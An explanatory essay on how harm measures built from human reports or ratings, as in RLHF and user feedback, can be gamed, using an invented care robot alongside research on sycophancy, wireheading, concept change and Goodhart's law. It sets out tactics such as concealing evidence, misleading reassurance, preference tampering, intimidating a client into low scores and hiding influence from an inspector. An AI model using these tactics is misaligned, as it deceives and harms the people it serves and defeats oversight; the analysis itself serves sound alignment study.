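# Gaming harm criteria defined by human reports or judgement

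## What does it mean to define harm by what people report or judge?

A harm criterion is a rule for deciding whether an outcome counts as harmful. Some criteria depend on facts an outsider could check, such as a broken hip or an emptied bank account. Others, called report-based criteria, depend on what people feel, judge or say about being harmed. Hospitals use a report-based criterion when they ask patients to rate their pain, as do regulators when they count complaints and AI companies when they collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from chatbot users.

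Report-based criteria are much older than AI, but AI developers now use them in a new way, turning people's verdicts into a harm score and training a system to lower it. The system can lower the score by preventing or repairing harm, but also by changing what people notice, believe or are willing to say. Lowering it by any means other than preventing or repairing harm is gaming, whether or not the system intends it. How to tell gaming from success depends on what the score was supposed to stand for, which the people who use such scores often leave open.

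### From verdicts to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that indicates how desirable an action or situation is. The system's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a language model's policy as a probability distribution over its possible responses to a prompt. Optimisation means repeatedly adjusting the policy to increase the expected reward.

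Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases its reward on people's opinions. Developers start with a language model that can already follow users' questions. They collect people's choices between pairs of responses and use them to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which responses people would favour. Then they optimise the language model against the preference model's scores, so a person doesn't have to grade every response.

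*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to harm. The researchers asked crowdworkers to provoke a language model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and to pick the more harmful of two replies at each turn. They let the workers interpret "harmless" as they saw fit, without giving a definition, and used the resulting preference scores as the reward.

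To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out and criticise, is that people choose noisily but lean towards the option that rates higher for them. The probability of choosing option c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where U is the chooser's utility and β measures consistency, with 0 meaning pure chance. For a rater who must pick the more harmful of two replies, A and B, with harm scores h(A) and h(B), this becomes:

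P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(h(A) − h(B))))

With β at 1, equal scores give a 50% chance of picking A, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It uses only those choices, so h is high where raters tend to see harm, and no separate measurement of harm corrects it.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) comes closer to a literal harm score. Its raters compare replies and also label each one +1 for harmful or −1 for harmless. The learned harm score, called a "cost", is kept separate from the reward for helpfulness. Users can also supply the signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the rewards used for an April 2025 update of GPT-4o. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on a heart emoji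 that users can attach to a reply, and lists other possible signals, including whether the user returns the next day.

### A robot and a weekly question

In an invented example, a home-care robot looks after a woman in her eighties who lives alone. It cooks, lifts her from bed to chair, sets out her tablets, reads her post aloud and keeps her company. Every Sunday evening, a screen displays the question, "how much were you harmed?" She answers with a number from 0, for not at all, to 10. Her answer is the harm score, and the robot's reward is the negative of that score, so a 7 gives a reward of −7 and the highest possible reward is 0. Training adjusts the robot's policy to lower her average answer. If the robot drops her on a Tuesday, the fall affects its training only through the number she enters on Sunday.

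### Felt, judged and reported harm

The number she enters is reported harm, an act of communication. It may draw on felt harm, meaning hurt such as the pain of a bruised arm, fear, or humiliation. It may also draw on judged harm, the conclusion that something harmed her, which either she or a rater can reach. Usually all three occur together. For example, the robot grips her arm too tightly, it hurts, she concludes that it harmed her, and she enters a 6.

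Felt, judged and reported harm can also occur separately. Suppose the robot stretches her stiff shoulder as her physiotherapist ordered. It hurts a good deal, but she thinks it is doing her good and enters 0, so the harm is only felt. In another week, she learns from an old bill that the robot has kept her on the wrong electricity tariff for a year. She never felt the loss and can't be bothered to report it, but she is sure it left her worse off, so the harm is only judged. There is only reported harm if she has a good week but enters a 6 because she hopes a bad score will bring back the human carer who used to visit.

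Real conversations show similar gaps. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. In one cluster, users sent messages that the assistant had drafted for them and immediately regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Their feelings, judgements and reports agreed. In another, users acted on conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed. Some lost money or damaged relationships, yet most still believed the theories and expressed no regret. Such cases were very rare, with around fifty in each cluster, and the researchers warn that people may also feel regret without telling the assistant.

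A definition of pain that relies on description can leave out those who cannot describe their pain. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) adopted a definition in 1979 that covered experiences "described in terms of" tissue damage. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) recounts critics' objections that this put too much weight on speech and neglected newborns, animals and people with impaired language. The revised definition drops the phrase, and its notes add that an inability to communicate does not rule out pain.

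### Whose verdict, and when

The evaluator is the person whose judgement sets the harm score. In the robot's case, the client is both the evaluator and the person at risk. In harmlessness training, these are usually different people. For example, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge replies about robbing banks, without consulting the bank clerks whom a robbery could harm. When a preference model replaces the crowdworkers, the score comes from a prediction of what such workers would have chosen.

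Raters also have a lot of latitude. A rating prompt in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) mentions offensive content, help with dangerous or illegal acts, and careless advice, but adds that harm can take many forms and leaves the choice to the rater's "overall judgement". Two conscientious raters could follow that instruction and disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that applied methods pool people's answers despite such disagreement, and that these methods confuse a judgement about one particular norm with an all-things-considered preference between the replies. In medicine, the IASP's task force said it was contentious who may judge that someone is in pain, with doctors, sufferers, drug companies, politicians and judges among those claiming the authority.

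What people report also depends on when they report it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in commercial use, reports that users often skip the thumbs-up when a model asks a clarifying question and click it when the final answer arrives. A model trained to predict these clicks therefore favours long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, while saying thanks or good night, which rewarded flattery. The developers judged such signals unsuitable as a direct training target, though they still used them to help rank candidate replies. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI likewise said that its model had become overly supportive because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

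Somebody chose Sunday evening as the time to ask people about harm from the care robot. By then, a sharp pain on Monday may have faded, and the effect of a wrong tablet may not show for months. Some harms take even longer to notice. Sharma and colleagues compare certain losses of self to those that happen in relationships, which people may recognise only years later.

### The case for asking

The best reason to define harm by what people report or judge, rather than by a list of bad outcomes, starts from what people know about their own lives. The client knows which of her chairs hurts her back, how much she dreads the hoist and what a missed phone call from her sister means to her. An observer sees little of that. When professionals have trusted their own view over the patient's, the results have sometimes been bad. *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?* describes a once widespread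 view that chronic pain without an identifiable physical cause was unreal, something patients had "made up". The 1979 definition was radical because it was meant to end that view.

Nursing went further when the American nurse Margo McCaffery wrote in 1968 that pain is "whatever the experiencing person says it is". According to the oncology nursing magazine ONS Voice, her definition became a touchstone for clinicians. Djordjevic (2023), who criticises the definition in *Pain cannot (just) be whatever the person says*, acknowledges that McCaffery was responding to the persistent undertreatment of pain. Djordjevic adds that undertreatment remains a real problem, so the definition has not solved the problem it was meant to solve. But a rule that errs towards believing patients at least puts the burden of proof on the clinicians who control treatment.

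Lists also invite paternalism. If "falls" is at the top of the robot's list, the safest policy is to keep the client in her armchair. But she may think going into the garden is worth the risk of a fall, and the decision should be hers because she would bear the injury. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI that replaces a person's value judgements with its own risks disempowering that person, even when the intention is good.

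People also differ in what they find harmful. One client finds it degrading to be washed by a machine and another prefers that to being washed by a stranger, so a fixed list of harms will be wrong about somebody. This is a reason to ask the person concerned. It is a weaker reason to average the views of paid raters. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current training methods for treating people's preferences as homogeneous and static.

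Last, asking people is easy. A thumbs-down takes one tap, and although paid comparisons cost more, they still spare the developer from having to define harm. Bai and colleagues expect human feedback to do best where people have complex intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize", and harm fits that description well. *Counterfactual harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, proposes a formal definition that measures harm by how much better off someone would have been under a default action. To apply it, a designer needs a causal model of what would have happened otherwise, which isn't needed to ask the Sunday question.

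### Two readings of the same number

These arguments differ on whether the client can be wrong about what harms her. If her answer deserves weight because she knows her life best, there must be a fact for her to know, and she could in principle be wrong about it. But if the reason is that nobody else has the standing to say what harms her, there may be no such fact beyond her answer.

On the evidential reading, her answer is evidence of something else, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues made this point to the IASP's task force. They wrote that the 1979 definition had confused what pain is with how to tell whether someone is in pain. They proposed defining pain as a kind of conscious experience and listing its signs separately, with speech as one sign among several. A draft note said that a person's report of pain should be "accepted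 as such and respected". The final version keeps only "respected", so a doctor can take the report seriously and still look for other signs.

Economists have had a parallel argument about welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them, so getting what they prefer cannot be the same as being well off. They still defend using preferences as evidence of welfare, provided that people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that this does not yet fully solve the problem. Someone still has to show when those conditions hold. For the client, that depends partly on what she knows about her own week, and the robot affects what she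 knows because it reads her the post.

On the constitutive reading, harm is whatever people feel or judge to be harm. McCaffery's sentence, read literally, is a constitutive definition. Few AI developers defend this view outright. After its GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly, which implies that feedback can mislead. But developers who train a model to maximise user feedback still treat that feedback as the thing that matters during training.

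### Where the readings disagree about gaming

The evidential reading makes gaming easy to define. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) supplies a formal version, which carries over to harm with a change of letters. Let H(s) be the harm that the client has in fact suffered in situation s. The robot never observes H(s). It receives only her answer:

A = d_s(H(s))

Here d_s stands for whatever turns harm into answers in that situation. If d_s leaves the number unchanged, a harm of 6 produces an answer of 6. The robot can then fix the problem, so that H falls to 2 and she enters 2. It can also leave H at 6 and bring about a situation in which d_s turns a 6 into a 2. The reward is −2 either way. Gaming is a fall in A that comes from a change in d_s, with no matching fall in H. This definition requires that H exists, but not that anyone can measure it.

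*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses "wireheading" only for interference with the measurement itself. It treats this as one kind of reward hacking, a broader category that also covers cases where the measurement works as designed but captures the goal badly. Designers can replace a badly chosen measure with a better one, but preventing wireheading requires a system that cannot gain control of its reward signal. The care robot fits this scheme awkwardly because the measuring instrument is the client, who is also the person the criterion should protect. A designer can seal off a sensor, but the robot has to talk to the client to do its job, and much of what it says could affect her answer.

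Suppose the robot's rough lifting leaves bruises, and over some weeks it persuades her that bruises are a normal thing to put up with in order to live at home. She stops minding and enters a 1. On the evidential reading, the robot has gamed the criterion if the bruises are still as bad for her as before. A consistent defender of the constitutive reading has to say that the harm itself has shrunk. That view has some plausibility, because people do come to terms with things, often with help, and theories of welfare disagree about cases like hers.

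Many defenders would rather add the condition that the client's judgement counts only if she has the facts, or only if nobody manipulated her into it. They can then still say that the criterion was gamed, but somebody other than the client must decide which of her judgements count. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) makes the same point about preferences. A designer who wants to follow what people would prefer if they were rational and informed has to apply a "corrective lens" to what they actually prefer, so the method no longer rests on observation alone.

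Some cases are gaming on almost any view. If the robot frightens her into entering a 1 while she still thinks the lifting harmed her badly, her report has changed but her judgement hasn't. That is an improvement only if the harm consists in what she reports, regardless of what she thinks.

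## How can reported harm fall while the harm stays the same?

Several steps lie between a harmful event and the harm score. After the event itself, the person perceives some of what happened, forms beliefs about it, and judges it by some standard of what counts as harm. She has feelings about it. She then speaks up or keeps quiet, and somebody decides whose answers to count:

event → perception → belief → standard → feeling → report → count

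In the formula A = d_s(H), the function d_s covers the steps from perception to report. A system that interferes with any of those steps, or with the count, can lower the score without changing the harm.

Suppose that on Tuesday the care robot sets out two blood-pressure tablets instead of one. The client gets dizzy, falls against the dresser and bruises her hip. On Thursday the pharmacy writes that she is using up her tablets too quickly. If the robot reads her the letter, she works out what happened and enters a harm score of 7 on Sunday. The robot can't undo the fall, but it can still bring the score down to 2. At most of the steps between the fall and the score, it could do this decently, as people do when they reassure, teach or comfort each other, or it could game the score.

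### What she perceives

The robot could leave out the letter when it reads her the post. She would then blame the fall on her own clumsiness and enter a 2. This concealment is the simplest form of perception shaping, which means changing what the evaluator notices or believes about the facts.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a similar case from 2017, in which developers used human feedback to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Training reinforced this behaviour because evaluators approved of what looked like a grasp. The developers dealt with this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

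Controlling what somebody sees is sometimes acceptable. A nurse may tell a patient to look away while she draws blood. The patient knows about the needle and can look if he wants to, whereas the client doesn't know about the letter. It also matters whether the missing fact would change the client's answer. She loses nothing relevant if the robot skips a furniture catalogue.

But suppose she once told the robot not to bother her with medical paperwork. Before the fall, she might say that this included the pharmacy's letter, and after it she might say that it didn't. Reading everything aloud wouldn't solve the problem, because a warning in the middle of forty minutes of small print is easy to miss. Anyone who reads out another person's post has to choose what to stress, and no rule settles every choice.

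### What she believes

The robot could also read her the whole letter and then explain it away. It might tell her that pharmacies often miscount and that people her age get dizzy when they stand up quickly. She would then have heard all the evidence and still believe that the fall was her own fault.

Isaac Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941) is about this kind of persuasion. Its robot, Herbie, can read minds and must not harm human beings. It knows how much the truth would hurt people, so it tells them what they long to hear. It assures the psychologist Susan Calvin that the colleague she loves returns her feelings, though he is about to marry someone else. If harm is whatever hurts at the time of asking, Herbie avoids harming Calvin until she learns the truth.

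Honest reassurance affects the same step. If a doctor has examined the client's hip and found nothing broken, the robot should tell her so. Her fear will ease, and she may report less harm because her belief is now more accurate. One way to distinguish reassurance from Herbie's kind of persuasion is to ask whether the speaker would have said something else if the facts had been different. An honest robot would have told the client about a fracture, but Herbie would have given Calvin the same answer whatever her colleague felt.

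This test catches lies and empty comfort, but it's less good at catching misleading omissions. The robot could report the doctor's finding accurately, add that the bruise should fade, and never mention the tablets. Each statement would pass the test, but together they would leave her with a false picture of the week. Conscientious carers disagree about how much a carer must volunteer, especially when the listener is frightened or tired.

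### The standard she judges by

Preference tampering changes what the evaluator wants, or the standard she judges by, so that she counts the same facts as less harmful. The robot that persuaded its client to put up with bruises did this. If it also persuaded her to put up with mix-ups over tablets, she would know exactly what happened on Tuesday and still enter a 2.

The robot could also change what the client wants. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. It could raise those ratings by making the user dependent on addictive games, because the user's preferences would then be easier to predict and satisfy. Similarly, the care robot could lead its client to want little besides television. If she no longer cared about the garden, she wouldn't complain that nobody takes her there.

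Education and therapy also change people's standards, and we usually welcome it. A physiotherapist explains that soreness after exercise is not an injury, and the client stops counting it as one. A therapist helps her get over a fear of falling that had kept her indoors. Both give her reasons or exercises that she can question and refuse, and both can work even if she knows what they are trying to do. A good physiotherapist also teaches her which pains she should report, which may increase the harm she reports. We have reason to be suspicious if the robot's lessons only make her more tolerant of the robot.

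It isn't proof, though, because some of those lessons may be right. Gaming is hardest to distinguish from legitimate influence at this step. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that tampering is hard to define precisely, even when intuitions about a particular case are clear. In their example, the assistant's true reward is the user's satisfaction according to "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation". To apply that definition, someone must already know which influences count as manipulation. If the client comes to accept her frailty after long talks with the robot, her friends might call it wisdom or giving up, and a transcript might not show which it was.

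### How the cases she sees can move her standard

A system that selects which cases people see may be able to shift their standard for harm without arguing for a different one, because people judge a case partly by comparison with the others they have seen. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested what happens when the thing people are looking for becomes rare.

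In one of their seven studies, 48 students looked at 800 computer-generated faces, one at a time, and decided whether each person was a threat. The researchers had used other people's ratings to scale the faces from unthreatening to very threatening. For one group, half the faces came from the threatening end throughout. For the other group, the threatening share was 50% for the first 200 faces and then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, the second group was judging faces threatening that it had earlier judged harmless, while the first group's judgements had hardly changed.

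Another of the studies asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 research proposals. The ambiguous ones included a plan to give people a plant that causes itching, presented as a remedy for it. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from 33.3% to 4.12%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. A similar shift occurred in a simpler task, judging whether dots were blue or purple. It persisted when participants were warned that blue dots would become rarer, and when they were told to stay consistent, even with a $10 bonus for the five most consistent.

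Suppose an honest robot cuts its mistakes from several a week to one a month. The client may then start to count small problems she used to overlook, such as lukewarm tea. The harm she reports would fall by less than the actual harm, so the harm score would understate the robot's improvement.

A robot that picks what she sees could also try the reverse, reading her a story about neglect in care homes every evening so that a bruised hip seems minor by comparison. There is less evidence for this effect. Levari and colleagues made the target more common in only one study, which used coloured dots and 22 students. As blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, participants called fewer borderline dots blue. None of the studies increased the share of threatening faces or unethical proposals.

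The severity of the cases may matter as well as their number. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Albrecht and Spektor, reports that a 2022 follow-up by Levari reduced or removed the effect by widening the range of the category that was becoming rare. If this carries over to harm, a few extreme stories could keep the client's standard from tightening as her own mishaps become rarer.

The shifts occurred among borderline cases, so they don't show that a robot could make a broken hip seem harmless. The students also made hundreds of judgements in a row about strangers and hypothetical studies, which is very different from reflecting on their own week. And because the scales for faces and proposals came from other people's ratings, the experiments show that judgements moved but not which ones were correct. Some concepts should shift with circumstances. Levari and colleagues point out that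 a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but that a police officer shouldn't start to treat jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. Harm probably includes both kinds of concept.

The effect also varies with feedback and age. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) notes that rarity can bias people in either direction, depending on whether they are told after each judgement if they were right. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, people who got this feedback became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. People without feedback shifted only weakly in the direction that Levari and colleagues found, and the shift was not statistically significant. The client seldom learns whether her Sunday answer was right, so her situation is closer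 to having no feedback. But she is in her eighties, and *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* found older people less sensitive to the effect.

Attempts to extend the finding to body size have given mixed results. A 2022 study found that young women who were shown thin bodies more and more often became more likely to judge ambiguous bodies as overweight. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that reruns psychology experiments, repeated the study in 2024 with 201 women and found no significant effect. It attributes this mostly to the study's design, which showed too few bodies in the range where a shift was likely.

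A trained model used as the evaluator could have the opposite bias to a person's. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network to sort items into two categories, then made one category rare. The network correctly identified practically all of the common items but only 61% of the rare ones. A harm-scoring model with that bias would miss a larger share of harms as they became rarer, though a network this small is weak evidence about the large models that developers use.

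### How she feels

The robot could put a sedative in her tea. She would know about the tablets and still think that such mistakes matter, but she wouldn't be upset, so she may well enter a 2. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an extreme version, in which a machine with the goal "make us happy" puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. He also imagines a machine with the goal "make us smile", which paralyses people's faces into permanent grins. This changes the sign others use to judge how people feel without changing the feeling itself.

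Repetition can have a milder numbing effect. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron spent 15 days texting 607 people headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Some headlines came once and others every day. On day 16, participants rated how unethical these acts and some new ones were, from 0 to 100. New acts averaged 80.85 and repeated ones 79.40. The researchers linked most of the difference to reduced anger. Each further repetition had less effect than the one before.

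A drop of about a point and a half wouldn't turn a 7 into a 2, and people may get used to headlines about strangers more easily than to their own bruises. Repetition also made the false headlines seem truer, with average truth ratings of 51.12 for repeated headlines and 47.33 for new ones. If the robot brought up the tablet mistake every morning, the client might become more certain that it happened and mind it slightly less.

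Feelings can also affect beliefs. In *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, participants saw a mixture of televisions and telephones and had to work out which kind of factory they were visiting. Those placed under threat needed less evidence than others to conclude that they were in the factory they didn't want. By the same logic, if the robot plays soothing music before the Sunday question, she may need more evidence before she blames the robot for the fall, though calming a frightened person before discussing bad news is normally kind.

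Pain relief is the clearest legitimate act here. If her hip hurts, the pain is part of the harm, and a painkiller relieves that part, so her lower answer is correct. But the painkiller could also hide a fracture and let her walk on it until it got worse. So it matters whether anyone has dealt with the cause of the pain, and whether she agreed to the drug knowing what it would do. Grief is harder to judge. After her sister's death, the client might ask for something to dull her grief. A doctor could reasonably prescribe it for a week and hesitate to do so for a year, but there is no clear point at which relief becomes numbing.

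### Whether she says so

A client may know the facts, think the mistake was serious and be upset about it, but still give it a low harm score. She might enter a 2 because the robot mentions every Sunday that people who give high scores sometimes end up in a care home. The robot could get a similar result with a screen that accepts low scores at once but asks for a written explanation of any score above 3.

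In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), people report less harm because they fear the machines that rule them and because the machines change how they feel. The machines exist to serve people and guard them from harm. They take away anything dangerous, including nearly everything worth doing, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Near the end, the main character sees a man whom surgery has left cheerful and without any memory of his fight against the machines. The main character hurriedly tells the machines that he is perfectly happy too. A survey would record both men as contented, even though one has lost part of his mind and the other is terrified.

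Gentle social pressure can change what people say. In *Moral conformity in a digital world*, participants judged people's moral character in private and then again in public, after hearing from others who were working with the experimenters. Their public judgements moved to match the others 43% of the time. In a second study, AI avatars applied the pressure, and 26 of 68 participants changed their answer to one question about fairness. Comparing private and public answers doesn't show whether people changed their minds or only went along with the group, and a designer who sees only the reported harm couldn't tell either.

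Diverting a complaint can sometimes help the client. The robot might tell her that the Sunday number goes to a software company and that she should ring the pharmacy about her tablets today. If the pharmacist sorts out the problem, she may not mention it on Sunday. Her complaint has reached somebody who can act on it, whereas the remark about care homes only stops her from complaining. But suppose that remark is true, and the company really does withdraw robots from clients who give high scores. The remark then informs her but also silences her. Hiding the policy from her would be wrong too, so the company would have to change it.

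### Whose answers count

A company would probably train its robots on the average answer from many clients. Suppose ten of its hundred clients are badly served and enter an 8 every week, while the other ninety enter a 2. The average is 2.6. If the ten cancel their contracts, it falls to 2.0, although nobody's care has improved. A robot could cause these cancellations by being slow and unpleasant with the clients who complain most.

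Harm can also prevent an answer without anyone intending it to. If the wrong tablets put the client in hospital, she isn't at home on Sunday to enter a 10, and if they kill her, she can't enter a score at all. Unless the designers decide how to score a missing answer, the robot may be penalised less for its worst mistakes than for causing a bruise.

Respondents can change for good reasons. A client whose needs are beyond the robot should move to a human carer, and average reported harm may fall when she leaves. The company can account for this by following up with clients who leave and including their outcomes in the results. If a client develops dementia, her daughter may have to answer for her. The daughter might notice an untreated bruise that her mother has forgotten, but miss how frightened her mother is of the hoist. Changing the respondent can therefore change the score even when the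 care stays the same, and neither woman's answers are a neutral baseline for the other's.

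## Does a harm score stay accurate once a system is rewarded for lowering it?

If a researcher collects the Sunday answers and nobody acts on them, a client who enters a 7 has probably had a worse week than one who enters a 2. The answers may become less accurate once the company trains its robots to lower them.

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this problem in monetary policy in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote his claim that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is better known in a shorter form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Neither version explains how or how badly the measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

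### Four ways a score can fail

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose the company tests many versions of the robot's software and keeps the one with the lowest average score. That version probably does less harm than most, but it probably also had some luck, such as unusually cheerful clients. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which the true quantity and the noise are independent and both follow a bell curve. Applied to harm, it becomes:

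expected true improvement = improvement in score × Var(harm) / (Var(harm) + Var(noise))

If harm and noise vary equally, a version that scores 4 points better than average should do only 2 points less harm than average. The company will be disappointed, but it still made the best choice available. For this reason, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* treats regressional failure as irrelevant to Goodhart's law, which suggests that something has gone unexpectedly wrong.

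Noise does more damage when very large errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. Errors that follow a bell curve produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a worst case in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter. A client's mood might move her answer by one point in most weeks, but a persuasive robot might move it by six. The 0-to-10 scale limits how wrong one answer can be, while a preference model's scores may have no such limit.

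Extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes the score into a range where its usual relation to harm no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can withstand. Among ordinary clients, a 1 usually means a better week than a 4, but a client who enters a 0 for fifty weeks running is no longer an ordinary case and may have stopped understanding the question. Preference models have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues explain that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

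Causal failure occurs when someone intervenes on something that used to connect the measure with the goal. The company might notice that calm clients report less harm and have every robot play soothing music before the Sunday question. Clients would then be calm because of the music, so their calm would no longer be a sign of a good week. In the crudest version, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone sets the measure directly, as when a teacher changes grades or a technician changes a 7 to a 2 in the database.

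Adversarial failure requires a second party whose goal differs from that of whoever chose the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with Campbell's law, that the more a social indicator is used for decisions, the more people corrupt it, and with the possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. The care robot that hides the pharmacy's letter is an example of adversarial failure, because the company wants less harm but rewards the robot for a lower answer.

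In the adversarial variant, an agent acts on the evaluator through the mechanism that the causal variant describes. Manheim and Garrabrant say that their standard cobra effect is a form of metric manipulation. Regressional and extremal failures can occur without anyone acting on the evaluator.

This division is less clear in training, though. Suppose one of a thousand software versions happens to flatter clients, and flattered clients enter lower harm scores. If the company keeps the version with the lowest score, it gets a robot that influences the evaluator, even though nobody designed it to flatter and it had no plan. Selection alone can therefore produce an adversary's strategy, as long as one of the versions tried happens to use it.

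### Prevention or influence

Whether a robot games its score also depends on what else it could do with the same effort. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. True harm and reported harm both start at 10, and the robot has 8 units of effort. Each unit of prevention removes 1 point of true harm, and the client's answer falls with it. Each unit of influence removes k points from her answer and leaves the true harm as it was. If p is the effort spent on prevention and i the effort spent on influence, then:

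p + i = 8

true harm = 10 − p

reported harm = 10 − p − k·i (but never below 0)

The robot's reward depends only on reported harm, so its best policy is to put each unit into whichever option lowers reported harm more. That option is prevention when k is below 1 and influence when k is above 1.

| k | Prevention | Influence | Reported harm | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
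| 0.99 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 8 | 1.92 | 10 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

When k is 0.5, the score is perfectly accurate, even though the robot would use any easier way to lower it. As k rises from 0.99 to 1.01, reported harm falls by 0.08 points while true harm rises by 8. A manager who saw only the scores would think the robot had improved slightly. Months of accurate scores from a weak persuader are therefore poor evidence that the scores will stay accurate for a stronger one.

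Persuasive skill raises k because k measures how far a given amount of effort lowers the client's answer. A skilled robot might need only a sentence to convince her that the fall was her own fault, where a clumsy one might need an hour. But a more capable robot may also get better at prevention. If a unit of effort spent on prevention removes m points instead of 1, the robot switches to persuasion when k exceeds m, so the result depends on which skill grows faster. There is some reason to expect k to grow faster in a system that mainly talks, because preventing a fall takes robot arms, handrails and a pharmacist who can be reached, while influencing an answer takes only conversation.

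The value of m also changes from day to day. Once the client has fallen, effort can no longer prevent the fall, so m is 0 for that harm and even a poor persuader gains more from influence than from effort, although treating the bruise would help a little. A robot could therefore be careful until Tuesday and start deceiving the client on Wednesday without any change in its skills.

The sudden switch at k = 1 comes from assuming that every unit of influence works equally well. The first excuse probably achieves more than the fifth. Suppose the first unit of influence removes 1.5 points and each further unit removes 0.2 points less than the one before (1.3, 1.1, 0.9). The robot now uses three units on influence and five on prevention, which leaves reported harm at 1.1 and true harm at 5. If the robot becomes 20% more persuasive, it uses four units on each, which leaves reported harm at 0.24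 and true harm at 6. With diminishing returns, the score loses accuracy gradually as the robot becomes more persuasive, and the robot still prevents some harm.

A penalty can also deter the robot from influencing the client. Suppose an inspector catches each unit of influence with probability q and adds F points to the harm score when she does. A unit of influence is then worth k − qF on average. With k at 1.25 and a penalty of 5 points, influence stops being worthwhile once the inspector catches more than 5% of it. With k at 2, she has to catch more than 20%. But a robot that is better at persuading the client may also be better at hiding its influence from an inspector, so she may catch less of it even though she needs to catch more.

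The model assumes that the robot finds its best policy. A real robot learns by trial and error, and it may never try persuasion, or try it too clumsily for training to reinforce it. The model also assumes that influence does no harm of its own, so it understates the harm done by a robot that frightens its client into silence.

### When the score leaves something out

Even a robot that never influences its client can serve her badly if the score covers only part of what matters. Her weekly answer might reflect pain and cold meals but not her savings, which she never checks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result about such incomplete objectives.

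In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, such as comfort, safety and savings. Her utility U is continuous and rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so the feasible states of the world s are those with C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum. The robot's objective covers only some of these attributes and rises with each one it covers. The robot changes the world step by step to raise this objective, until it reaches the highest feasible value or gets arbitrarily close to it.

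Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. This is because if any savings were left, the robot could raise its objective by giving up a little of them for a little more comfort, so the process would not have settled yet.

This might still leave the client better off overall, and their second theorem gives the conditions under which it doesn't. For each level of utility u, however low, the theorem considers the set of feasible states in which she has at least u. If this set is always compact, which here means closed and bounded, then moving too far in any direction makes the state either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, the robot eventually brings her utility down to u or lower, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set is not always compact, there is some incomplete objective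 that the robot can pursue without this guaranteed loss.

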